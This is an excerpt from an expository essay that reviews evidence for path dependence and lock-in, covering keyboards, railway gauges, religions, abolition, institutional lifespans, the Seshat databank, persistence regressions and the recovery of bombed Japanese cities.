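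Their evidence is convincing about the design but less so about what happened afterwards. Dvorak designed his keyboard for later machines, and QWERTY's rivals in the 1890s included typewriters with no typebars to jam. Arthur thought the most common real cases of lock-in begin with a sensible choice whose reasons later disappear, and QWERTY may well be one of them.

### Three degrees of path dependence

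Part of the dispute was over what David had claimed. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees and illustrated them with VHS's victory over Betamax, a rival video format. In the first degree, the starting point affects the outcome but does no harm, as if the two formats had been equally good and VHS had won by chance. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, the mistake was avoidable because people knew enough to do better and had a practical way to do it. For example, most buyers might have preferred Betamax from the start but chosen VHS because none of them knew that the others agreed.

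Liebowitz and Margolis think only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that it is rare at best. If everyone can see that a rival technology will be better in the end, its owner can sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. They put David's QWERTY keyboard example in this category, because an employer who could recover the cost of retraining typists in ten days would have been foolish not to retrain them.

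According to Puffert, David replied that the idea of third-degree path dependence was incoherent and that his critics had misunderstood the issue. Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, quote a later statement by David that an "obsession with the specter of inefficiency" had not motivated him. That is a little hard to reconcile with his remark about the wrong system, but he is right that lock-in and inefficiency are separate questions. QWERTY could be locked in without being worse than Dvorak, provided that another layout would have become the standard if a few early events had gone differently. For anyone interested in long-run states, the important question is whether those events could have changed the outcome, and the typing trials can't answer it.

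### Railway gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is better evidence because different regions chose different gauges and kept them. According to Puffert, the gauge on over half of the world's railways, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a system of horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. Stephenson used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many engineers today would prefer a broader gauge but don't think changing it would be worth the cost.

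New railways nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, so early choices spread to nearby lines. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use. Australia and Argentina still have three each, and the gauge still changes at the border between France and Spain. Comparing these regions is the closest we can get to rerunning the same process. They ended up with different gauges, often because of who happened to build the first line, and regions that later settled on one standard always chose one of the earliest gauges. The regions were not fully independent, since engineers moved between them and followed the same fashions for broad and then narrow track. But fashion alone can't explain why the differences lasted after everyone could see that a common gauge would be better.

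Ecologists count a community as stable only if it outlasts every individual present at the start, and the gauges also pass this test. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauges have survived because railways replace equipment piece by piece, and each new wheel must fit the existing rails.

Lock-in of this kind ends when switching becomes worth the expense. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its broad gauge in 1892, and North America standardised quickly once long-distance traffic grew. Spain has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Britain also kept its small coal wagons until after the Second World War, although Puffert cites research by the historian Peter Scott suggesting that larger ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. The mines owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways to carry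 them or pay compensation. The small wagons soon disappeared after the government nationalised both industries. Property law had been holding the arrangement in place, so anyone who studied only the wagons and the track would have overestimated how permanent it was.

### Whether a case study can show that an event was chance

Vergne thinks that no case study can establish path dependence, because none can show that the path arose by chance. He uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a sequence is random if no computer program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Chaitin showed that it is often impossible to prove that a given sequence is random in this sense. Vergne concludes that historians can't prove that the order in which people adopted QWERTY was random.

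Vergne adds that twenty adoptions of one technology in a row look more like good marketing than luck. But Arthur's model doesn't require such a run. With the payoffs above, the decisive lead usually builds up over hundreds of mixed choices.

His next argument, which is harder to answer, is that any two technologies differ in some way, so a critic can always find a difference that might explain the result. Arthur noted that VHS and Betamax had similar prices, launch dates and early market shares, and inferred that VHS had won by luck. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that VHS tapes recorded for longer. Other researchers have emphasised how quickly the makers of VHS could produce machines. The formats competed only once, so nobody can vary these factors one at a time to see which mattered.

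There is also no agreed date by which a market should have locked in. Buyers abandoned VHS for DVDs, so the victory of VHS could be called either lock-in or a passing phase. For these reasons, *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence* (Durand and Vergne, 2010) recommends moving away from historical cases to simulations, experiments and counterfactual investigation, which means working out what would have followed if some event had gone differently. In a simulation, researchers know which events are random because they built them in, and they can rerun it with new random numbers. In a laboratory, they can ask many groups of volunteers to choose between the same two platforms and count how often each wins.

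Garud and colleagues reply that these methods are no more objective. Whoever builds the simulation decides how much chance to include, how strong the feedback is and when to stop. A process that looks path independent in a simulation may also be path dependent in the world, where events the simulation left out can happen. They are right that a simulation alone can't show what happened to typewriters. But other people can change its assumptions and see whether the result still holds, which is much harder to do with a historian's interpretation.

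They also object to treating early events as pure chance. The physicist William Shockley's move to California helped to create Silicon Valley. He had failed to find suitable investors in the east, and Frederick Terman at Stanford was deliberately trying to build up a local electronics industry, so the move was less a matter of luck than it can appear. They argue that people constantly work to create, strengthen and escape from paths, so "lock-in" is only a temporary stabilisation.

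Both sides ask for a stricter kind of chance than path dependence requires. Arthur defined small events as ones outside the observer's knowledge, and a deliberate choice can still be an accident with respect to the final result. Stephenson had good reasons for using a gauge he knew, but they had nothing to do with the needs of a train travelling at 300 kilometres per hour, and a different engineer would have had equally good reasons for another gauge. Historians can often show that a choice was accidental in this sense. Almost everyone would agree that QWERTY is "temporary", in that it will disappear some day. But a state that lasts for twenty years and one that lasts for twenty thousand are both temporary, so it is more useful to ask how quickly such states end.

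### Confucianism, Christianity and the abolition of slavery

Keyboards and railways matter to theories of the long-run future mainly as models for the more important lock-in of values and political institutions. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) uses Confucianism in China as an example. Before China's unification in 221 BC, Confucians competed with Legalists, Mohists, Daoists and others. In the traditional account, Emperor Wu of Han (ruled 141–87 BC) made Confucianism the official doctrine, and the imperial state kept it for most of the next two thousand years.

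Historians dispute how Confucianism first gained its position. Liang Cai's *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014) argues that Confucians were a small minority among Emperor Wu's leading officials and rose only after a witchcraft scandal at the end of his reign destroyed much of the existing elite. If Cai is right, Confucianism owed its position more to an accident and less to an emperor's decision, which strengthens the case for path dependence.

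The dispute about continuity is more damaging. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, many rulers supported Buddhism or Daoism. The Confucianism that later dominated the civil service examinations was largely that of Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century philosopher whose own government banned his teaching. It became the basis of the examinations under the Mongols, more than a thousand years after Emperor Wu, and remained so until the court abolished them in 1905. Many historians also think that imperial government owed as much to Legalism as to Confucius. If the variable is the books that officials had to study, the stable state lasted a very long time, with interruptions, but it is much less clear that the values lasted.

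Scholars disagree about whether Christianity's success in the Roman Empire depended on the emperor Constantine's decision to convert. He converted around 312, when Christians were still a minority. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark suggested that their number had grown steadily by 40% a decade, from about 1,000 in the year 40 to about 34 million in 350, more than half the population. On this view, Christianity would have prevailed without Constantine. Historians such as Ramsay MacMullen give more weight to the money, privileges and force that emperors used to promote it after 312.

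We can't use Stark's arithmetic to choose between them. He chose the growth rate to fit estimates of how many Christians there were around the year 300, so the fit doesn't confirm the theory. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. At 30% a decade, the same 1,000 people would have become only 3.4 million by 350. Christian majorities also didn't always last. Egypt, Syria and much of North Africa were largely Christian before the Arab conquests of the seventh century, but most of their people became Muslims over the following centuries.

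Abolition is the most important of these cases for claims about moral progress, and historians disagree about its cause. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to end slavery in most of its colonies. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain acted when its Caribbean plantations were in economic decline. If so, other industrial economies might have done the same sooner or later, which would make abolition a case of convergence. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Britain gave it up. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) traces organised British abolitionism to the political crisis of the American Revolution, and MacAskill relies on Brown to argue that abolition might never have happened.

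Drescher's evidence weakens the simplest economic explanation, but it doesn't show that abolition depended on the particular campaign Britain had. A different campaign might have succeeded fifty years later. Comparing countries provides limited help because Britain used treaties and its navy to press other states to follow, so their abolitions were not independent cases.

France is an exception, because its first abolition of slavery did not survive a change of government. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again in 1848. Even the later, worldwide abolition did not prevent Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union from forcing millions of people to work in camps.

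### Seven survivors out of a thousand

Writers who want examples of lock-in tend to choose things that have lasted. This is selection on the outcome, and it can make institutions look locked in when none of them are. Suppose that 1,000 institutions start at the same time and that each has a 1% chance of ending in any year, however old it is. The expected number left is about 366 after a century and about 7 after 500 years (1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

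By construction, those seven are no more secure than the ones that ended in the first year were, and each will last only about another century on average. They would still look extremely stable, because each has outlasted more than 99% of its contemporaries and has probably survived wars and bad rulers.

A historian who studied the seven would also find features that seem to explain their success. Suppose the historian checks 100 features that have no effect on survival, such as whether the founder was a soldier, and that half of the original institutions had each feature. The chance that at least six of the seven survivors have any given feature is 8 in 128, so the historian should expect all or nearly all the survivors to share about six of these irrelevant features.

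If institutions instead became locked in, so that those surviving their first century faced a yearly risk of only 0.1% afterwards, about 245 of the 1,000 would still exist after 500 years. Someone who knows that seven old institutions exist, but not how many failed, can't tell whether they are the last of a thousand or most of a group of ten. The survival of Confucianism and Christianity is hard to interpret for the same reason. Manichaeism, a religion founded in the third century, spread from the Roman Empire to China and then died out, but it seldom appears in discussions of lock-in.

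The remedy is to define the population before looking at which members lasted. For religions, one might take every movement with at least 1,000 followers in some region in the year 100. The list should include failures and near misses, such as movements that briefly won a ruler's support and then lost it. The yearly hazard is the number of endings divided by the members' combined years of existence. If 50 institutions existed for a combined 6,000 years and 30 of them ended, the hazard is 0.5% a year, but leaving out those 30 would give an estimate of zero.

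### How long empires, states and constitutions last

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) examined 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes fitted a constant hazard, meaning that an empire that had lasted three centuries was no safer than a new one. At that rate, an empire has about a 10% chance of lasting 500 years and a 1% chance of lasting 1,000, so we don't need a special explanation for a few very old ones.

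A sample of 41 is too small to rule out a moderate change in the hazard with age. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

The rise in risk with age counts against the idea that states generally use each period of security to secure a longer one, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Fragile states tend to fall first, which by itself would make risk appear to fall with age, so finding a rise is stronger evidence. However, short-lived states are the most likely to be missing from the records. If many are missing, young states were in more danger than the records suggest, and the real rise in risk was smaller. None of these states had modern surveillance or an AI to enforce its laws, so the study can't refute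 a claim about what such technology would do. But that claim has to rest on the technology, because the record of earlier states doesn't support it.

Constitutions are easier to study because most have clear dates of adoption and replacement. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that half of constitutions last no more than about 19 years and that only 19% reach the age of 50. If constitutions had the same chance of ending every year, about 3.6% to match that median, 16% would reach 50, so the average constitution gains little security from having survived a few decades. Because their data included constitutions that failed, they could also compare these with the ones that lasted, and they found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were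 easier to amend, more detailed, and written with the participation of more groups.

The United States Constitution is unusually long-lived even in this population. At a hazard of 3.6% a year, a constitution would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting from 1789 until now. Even if all 900 had started in that year, we would expect fewer than one to survive, and most of them started much later. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the American hazard has probably been well below the average. Arguably, though, the amendments after the Civil War changed the document so much that it should count as a new one. Starting the clock in 1870 would raise the chance to about 1 in 300, and a few survivors of that age would not be surprising.

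Values are harder to count, because people rarely agree on when a value system began or ended. Laws that express values would be a workable substitute. For the abolition of slavery, one could list every country that has ever passed a ban, add up the years each ban lasted, and count the times a government brought slavery back. This count would include France's first ban, which was reversed in 1802 after eight years, whereas a list of countries that ban slavery today would reflect only the French ban of 1848.

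## Comparisons across many past societies

One way to avoid selecting cases by their outcomes is to fix the list of cases before looking at what became of them. Seshat, a databank that Peter Turchin, Harvey Whitehouse and Pieter François founded in 2011, is a large attempt to do this for whole societies. It covers every inhabited continent, so researchers can test whether societies with little or no contact developed in the same way, as a convergence claim would predict.

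### How Seshat turns history into numbers

*Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) uses data on 414 polities from 30 areas. A polity is any independent political unit, from a single village to an empire. The team divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, such as a river basin or an island. Centralised states appeared early in one area, late in another, and somewhere in between in the third. The team then listed which polity held each area at every century mark, working back from about 1800 or 1900 to the start of farming.

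Research assistants coded 51 variables for each polity, and historians and archaeologists checked the results. Some variables are numbers, such as the population of the largest town. Others record whether the polity had features such as professional judges, coins or written history. The Seshat website gives reasons and references for the codes, so other scholars can challenge them.

Experts often disagree, and for about 3,700 of the 21,000 entries nobody could supply even a rough value. Turchin and colleagues therefore made 20 copies of the data with every entry filled in. If two experts disagreed, each one's answer went into about half the copies. If a population was given as 1,000 to 2,000, each copy got a random draw from a bell curve centred on 1,500. For an entry with no information, the team estimated a value from the polity's other variables and added a random error. If an analysis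 gives similar results on all 20 copies, those results don't depend much on any one way of filling the gaps.

The century marks also bias the sample. The Seshat team left out polities that rose and fell between two marks, so a state that lasted 40 years had only a 40% chance of inclusion. The database therefore has too few short-lived states, and anyone using it to estimate hazard rates would have to correct for that.

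### A single dimension of complexity

The team combined the 51 variables into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, record-keeping, types of written text, and money. Polities that scored high on one tended to score high on the others. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

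Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the nine scores that varies most from polity to polity. Turchin and colleagues found that this sum captured 77.2% of the variation. It would have captured about 11% if the nine characteristics had been unrelated, and 100% if they had been perfectly correlated. They call this sum social complexity, and stress that a higher score doesn't mean a better society.

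They also tested whether the same relationships held everywhere. Leaving out one region at a time, they used the other nine to work out how the characteristics were related, and then predicted each characteristic in the missing region from the rest. They scored the predictions with

ρ² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(average − actual)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. The median score was 0.62 overall, 0.91 for North America and only 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where just eight polities had complete records. One characteristic in South America scored −24.57. A score that low can arise when the polities hardly differ on a characteristic, because the bottom of the fraction is then tiny and even small errors look enormous.

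None of this shows convergence. A single dimension shows which features go together, whereas convergence is about where societies end up and would require the differences between regions to shrink. Length, weight, crew size and engine power go together in ships, but shipbuilders aren't converging on one size of ship. Complexity generally rose over the millennia, but regions still differed greatly in 1900, and most areas had gone through declines, some dramatic. Some collapses also barely changed an area's score, because a large neighbour took over the area as soon as an empire fell.

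Shared history could explain part of the pattern. Eurasian states copied writing, coins and methods of administration from one another, so the correlations may reflect a few inventions that spread together. North America's high score is the best evidence against this, since its societies had no part in that copying, but the score comes from only 11 polities. There are also plausible reasons for the features to go together, such as a large population needing more levels of officials.

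The result also depends on the choice of variables. Three of the nine characteristics measure size, so some of the correlation is almost automatic. Turchin and colleagues argue that if they had favoured the institutions of particular cultures, the correlations would have been weaker and would have differed between regions. This fairly answers the charge of Western bias, but nearly all the variables describe things that states do. The intricate marriage rules of the Aranda in Australia, which the team mentions as another kind of complexity, don't count towards the score. If the team had added nine characteristics unrelated to the first nine or to each other, the same component would have captured only 38.6% of the variation.

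*The two types of society*, a reanalysis of Seshat, offers something closer to evidence of attractors. It sorts the polities into five clusters, which form two large groups, one of simpler societies and one of more complex ones, with a single cluster between them. A system with two attractors would produce this pattern, because societies would spend little time between them. The pattern would also appear if empires kept absorbing medium-sized neighbours, even if no society returned to its old level after a shock. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a shrunken state may recover more easily if it keeps its writing and money, as Italy did after the fall of Rome, but they didn't test this.

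### Moralising gods and missing data

The best-known dispute over Seshat concerns religion. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in gods who punish people for wronging each other helped strangers cooperate, which allowed societies to grow large. If so, social complexity should have risen faster after such beliefs appeared.

Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, published in *Nature*. In the twelve areas with data from both before and after the first evidence of moralising gods, complexity rose over five times faster before than after. In ten of these, the gods appeared within a century of a society reaching a level of complexity that corresponded to roughly a million people. Another ten areas had no evidence of moralising gods before colonial rule, and only one polity in them, the short-lived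 Inca Empire, had reached that level. Whitehouse and colleagues suggested that very large societies might need such gods to hold together. This is close to a convergence claim, in which any society that grows large enough either adopts a moralising religion or breaks up.

*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) then examined the data and code. Of the 801 observations of moralising gods, 490 (61%) were marked "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code had changed all 490 to "absent", which the *Nature* paper didn't mention. Across the twelve areas, only one observation from before moralising gods first appeared was a known absence. The mistake is surprising because Turchin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the *Nature* paper, had warned in 2018 that replacing unknown values with "absent" tends to bias results.

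A belief enters the databank only if somebody wrote it down, the text survived, and modern scholars found and understood it. Beheim and colleagues point out that each step tends to make the first recorded date later than the true one. Archaeologists can detect a large town or a palace without any writing, so beliefs would appear in the data later than social complexity even if the two had arisen together. In Hawai'i, the data dated belief in moralising gods to the arrival of the Europeans who first wrote about local beliefs, although later accounts of Polynesian religion suggest that it was much older.

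Beheim and colleagues showed how fragile the result was by moving each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step in the data. With that change, complexity rose faster after the gods appeared than before. For example, suppose an area has a complexity of 0.3 until an empire conquers it, and 0.6 at the next century mark, when the conquerors' religion also enters the record. The jump counts as growth before the gods appeared. If their first appearance is moved back a century, the same jump counts as growth afterward. In three areas, the recorded population rose from a few thousand to between 18 and 22 million within a century, because the coders gave the conquered area the population of the whole empire.

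In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, one of the original team replied that the critics had mishandled areas where belief in these gods arrived by conquest or spread from societies that were already complex. The objection is reasonable, since moving the date back can put an empire's religion in a place before the empire arrived. But when Beheim and colleagues used only the six areas without conquest or missionaries, they found no significant difference between the growth of social complexity before and after moralizing gods appeared. Moving the dates back by 300 years again put the gods first. With so few areas and such uncertain dates, the data couldn't show which came first.

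The original team retracted the paper in 2021. Retraction Watch reported that the team's own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions. In *Big Gods and big science* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues explain the error differently from their critics. They say many "unknown" entries should have read "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, because scholars had enough evidence to infer that the beliefs were missing.

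Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) coded the religions again and gave written reasons for each decision. Their paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, replaced the old yes-or-no measure with a score based on seven questions, such as whether morality was the religion's main concern and whether punishment fell on the guilty person or the whole group. They found that societies shifted to a strongly moralising religion, on average, about 300 years after passing the level of complexity typical of a society of 200,000 people. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) also reported that correcting the errors did not change their main findings.

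The order of events stayed the same, but the explanation changed. Turchin and colleagues tried to predict each century's complexity from conditions a century earlier. Military technology, cavalry and farm productivity all helped to predict it, while moralising religion had a slightly negative effect that was not statistically significant. Once they took war and farming into account, complexity didn't help to predict moralising religion either. They concluded that the same pressures had produced both complexity and moralising religion. On this account, size alone does not lead a society to moralising religion, and a large society that faced neither military competition nor the demands of farming might never develop it.

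The new dates still depend on inference. If a society lacked some belief at a known date, the coders could extend that absence back in time until they reached a conquest, a migration or close contact with another culture. For Latium, the region around Rome, Seshat's *Moralizing Supernatural Concern and Punishment* infers that morality was not religion's main concern from 3600 to 510 BC, partly from the Twelve Tables, a Roman law code of about 450 BC. The rule assumes that cultures change slowly unless something disturbs them. That may be true, but because these entries rely on the assumption, they can't be used to test whether religions persist.

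The stricter definition also favours late dates. Some weaker element of moral punishment appeared on average about 1,000 years before moral concern became primary, with a median gap of 450 years. Since strongly moralising religion lagged complexity by only about 300 years, weaker forms probably preceded complexity in many places. Turchin and colleagues tested these weaker forms too and found no significant effect on complexity. They also say that their main result held when they dropped the inferred entries. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) argue in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* that problems with the data and the causal reasoning leave the question unresolved. A method that depends on which of two things came first is unreliable when the records of one start later than the records of the other.

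### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between the marriage customs of about 350 peoples. Francis Galton asked how many were independent cases, since some peoples might have copied their customs from neighbours or inherited them from a common ancestor. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

Suppose two customs are unrelated and a society has a one in two chance of having each. The chance that it has both or neither is then one in two. The chance that three ancestral societies all fit this pattern is 1 in 8. If they do, and each has ten descendants that keep its customs, all 30 descendants will fit it too. A researcher who treated those 30 societies as independent would put the chance of a coincidence at about 1 in a billion, or (½)³⁰.

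One answer is to include the relationships between societies in the statistics. When Turchin and colleagues predicted an area's religion, they allowed for the religions of other areas a century earlier, giving more weight to nearby areas and to societies with related languages. An area 1,000 kilometres away counted for 37% as much as one next door, and an area 3,000 kilometres away for 5%. This method works less well where the weights don't match real contact. Buddhism and Islam, for example, both spread over very long distances between speakers of unrelated languages.

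Currie, Greenhill and colleagues (2010), in *Rise and fall of political complexity in island South-East Asia*, instead used the relatedness of societies as evidence. They studied Austronesian societies, whose languages descend from a common ancestor and stretch from Madagascar to Easter Island. As Discover's *How Societies Slowly Rise—and Suddenly Fall* explains, they used similarities between the languages to build a family tree of 84 societies, much as biologists use genes. They placed each society on a scale from loosely organised tribes to states. Then they compared several models of political change by how likely each was to produce the societies at the tips of the tree through changes along its branches. This method allowed ten sister societies with the same political system to count as one change in their shared ancestor.

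In the model that fitted best, societies rose and fell one step at a time. A model that also allowed bigger drops fitted almost as well. Models that let societies skip steps on the way up fitted less well. *Societies evolve slowly, just like biological species* (2010) gives the team's suggested reasons, including the difficulty of reorganising large institutions.

This result shows the order in which societies moved through levels of political organisation, but not the level at which they will stay. Since societies in the best model also moved down, it gives no support to the idea that statehood is permanent. It also depends on the assumption that political systems were inherited along with languages. An earlier study cited by Whitehouse and colleagues used a similar method and found that belief in supernatural punishment came before political complexity in Austronesian societies, the reverse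 of the order in the Seshat data.

### The Americas and Afro-Eurasia

The best way round Galton's problem is to compare societies that had no contact with each other. People reached the Americas at least 15,000 years ago and had almost no contact with Afro-Eurasia until 1492, beyond a few visitors such as the Norse. By then both hemispheres had farming, cities, kings, armies, taxes and temples, and Mesoamericans had invented writing independently. This is the nearest thing we have to a repeat of civilisation's development, and good evidence that political states don't depend on a single lucky invention.

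Turchin and colleagues also found that American societies were less complex than Eurasian ones at the time of contact. The Incas ran an empire of millions without writing in the usual sense, keeping records on knotted cords. Of the seven indigenous American religions in the revised Seshat data, Turchin and colleagues report that moralising punishment was minimal or absent in five, while experts disagree about the other two. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that societies converge on the state than that they converge on a type of religion. Someone defending convergence on religion could argue that American empires were too young to have developed a moralising one, but would then need to say how old an empire has to be.

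The comparison also makes the role of cavalry in the later analysis harder to interpret. No American society had cavalry before the Spanish came, because horses had died out in the Americas about 10,000 years earlier. Part of the apparent effect of cavalry may therefore come from other differences between the hemispheres, such as their crops, diseases and draught animals, and two hemispheres are too few to separate these causes.

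The two runs also started from similar conditions, with the same species living by hunting and gathering as the same ice age ended. Their similar outcomes show that small accidents didn't prevent the rise of states, but they show little about what would have happened with a different species or climate.

Suppose two separate histories both produced states. With a flat prior on how often this happens, the chance that a third would do so is 3 in 4. Australia is arguably a third separate history. People lived there for some 50,000 years with little outside contact, and no state arose before the British came in 1788. Counting it lowers the chance for the next case to 3 in 5. It is probably right to object that Australia had few plants suited to farming, but this objection narrows the claim that societies tend to develop states to societies with good crops.

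### Regressions across several centuries

Other studies test whether differences between places have lasted. In a persistence regression, an economist uses a feature of each place centuries ago to predict a feature of the same place today. For instance, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012) that German towns whose people murdered Jews during the Black Death of 1348–50 had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s. Results like this seem to count against convergence, because the towns still differed after nearly 600 years.

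Many of these studies report very high t-statistics. A t-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. With plenty of independent observations, chance alone produces a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. According to Morgan Kelly's slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 of 25 persistence studies had a t-statistic above 3.3 and six had one above 5.1, values that chance alone would almost never produce.

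Neighbouring towns, however, tend to have similar soils, incomes and histories, so they are not independent and Galton's problem applies here too. Suppose a study of 100 towns finds a correlation of 0.5 between a past event and a modern outcome. If the towns were independent, the t-statistic would be 5.7, and chance would produce a correlation at least that large less than one time in a million. If they contain only as much information as eight independent places, the t-statistic is 1.4, and chance would produce such a correlation about a fifth of the time.

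Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, tested how serious this was with artificial data. The data were like the heights of towns on a randomly generated landscape of hills and valleys, where nearby points have similar heights. Such heights have a realistic spatial pattern but no connection with history. Kelly first used one set of heights to predict another and found that the usual formulas could misstate significance by several orders of magnitude, even when places were correlated only over modest distances.

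Kelly then put this noise into 27 published studies. In most of them, the regression often fit better when noise replaced the historical variable. When noise replaced the modern outcome instead, the historical variable could still "explain" it at high levels of significance. Studies were at risk if their errors were similar in neighbouring places, which economists can check with a standard measure called the Moran statistic.

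Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, instead applied three basic checks for broad geographical trends, such as incomes that rise steadily from south to north, to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by over half, and most of the well-known results lost statistical significance. Conley and Kelly (2025), in *The standard errors of persistence*, have since developed a new regression procedure and two diagnostic tests for the problem.

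These results show that a high t-statistic is poor evidence of persistence, but the past may still have an effect. Removing broad trends can also remove real effects of history. If an old empire made the whole south of a country poorer, its effect would look like a trend from south to north, and correcting for that trend would hide it.

Defenders of persistence research can also point to studies that compare close neighbours. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) examined the mita, a system under which Spain forced communities to send a seventh of their men to the mines between 1573 and 1812. Dell compared districts near the boundary of the mita area and estimated that the system had lowered modern household consumption inside it by around 25%. A trend across the whole of Peru can't easily explain a sudden difference at an old boundary. Voigtländer and Voth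 compared nearby towns and found that the link with medieval violence was weaker in those with more trade or immigration. This suggests that the attitudes persisted partly because there was little outside influence to disturb them.

Even a real effect of the distant past is compatible with convergence. Suppose two groups of towns differ in 1350 and the difference shrinks by 10% every 25 years. About 8% of it will remain in 1950, and researchers with a large enough sample will detect this and report six centuries of persistence, although the towns have been converging all along. Data from an intermediate date would help distinguish steady convergence from a locked-in difference. With steady convergence, about 19% of the original difference would remain in 1750, more than twice as much as in 1950, whereas a locked-in difference would be about the same size at both dates.

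## What happens after a shock

Two towns may stay different for centuries because something returns each of them to its own state after a disturbance, or only because nothing has disturbed them. To tell which, researchers can use a perturbation test, in which they find a shock that pushed a system out of its state and check whether the system returned. It should return if the state is an attractor and the shock wasn't too big. With an AI model, researchers can cause the shock themselves, for instance by giving the model a different conversation partner. They can't do this with a city, so economists have studied whether bombed cities grew back.

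### The shock regression

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, turned the idea into a regression. They let s be the natural logarithm of a city's share of the national population, and assumed that each city has a normal value Ω from which it deviates by ε:

s_t = Ω + ε_t

ε_(t+1) = ρ ε_t + ν_(t+1)

Here ν is a new shock, and ρ, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of a deviation that remains one period later. If bombing gives a shock ν to a city at its normal share, the deviation becomes ρν over the next period, so the log share changes by (ρ − 1)ν, plus any later shock. Regressing growth after the war on the change that the war caused therefore estimates ρ − 1. The coefficient is −1 if cities recover completely and 0 if the loss is permanent.

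A hypothetical city had 1% of its country's people in 1940 and 0.7% in 1947. Its log share fell by 0.357, since ln 0.7 = −0.357. If the coefficient is −1, the log share then rises by 0.357 and the city returns to 1%. If the coefficient is −0.5, the log share rises by half as much and the city ends up with 0.84%. If the coefficient is 0, the city stays at 0.7%.

Recorded city populations changed during the war for reasons besides bombing, and some of these can look like a recovery. If officials missed a tenth of a city's residents in the 1947 census, the city would seem to shrink during the war and then grow unusually fast. Davis and Weinstein therefore used only the part of the wartime change they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. These two measures explained about 41% of the variation in wartime growth.

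### Japanese cities and their industries

The American bombing of Japan in the Second World War comes close to a controlled experiment. It destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people, but around 80% of the 303 cities in the sample escaped almost untouched, often by luck. The crew that bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945 had meant to bomb Kokura, but cloud hid it. The heaviest raids came within five months and left harbours, rivers and plains unchanged.

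For growth between 1947 and 1960, Davis and Weinstein found a coefficient of −1.048, so the typical city regained its whole share. The bombers might have hit fast-growing cities hardest, though, and those cities would have grown quickly afterwards anyway. Allowing for growth before the war changed the coefficient to −0.759, which would bring the invented city back to 0.92% by 1960. With the period extended to 1965, the coefficient was −1.027. Government rebuilding money explains little of the recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth, out of totals between 55% and 96%.

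A more serious objection is that much of the recovery may have been refugees going home, since most of the missing people were still alive. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged only 1% of residents. Hiroshima is the best evidence against this objection. The bomb killed at least a fifth of its people, and its population still returned to its pre-war trend, although it took longer than other cities.

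A return to the old state after a shock doesn't show that it was the only stable one, because the shock may have been too small to cause a shift to another. Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, looked for such shifts in manufacturing, where output fell by almost 90% between 1941 and 1946. If each place has one stable size, a graph of growth after the war against the change during it should show a single line with a slope of −1. If there is also a lower stable size, places that shrank past the threshold between the two should lie on a parallel line below the main one, because they recover only part of the way.

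Across 98 cities, the coefficient for total manufacturing was −0.737. Across 325 city-industry pairs it was −0.655, or −0.747 without Hiroshima. Individual industries are a harder test than population, because geography seldom requires a city to make ceramics instead of machinery. In both sets of data, a model with a single stable size scored best on a measure that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters.

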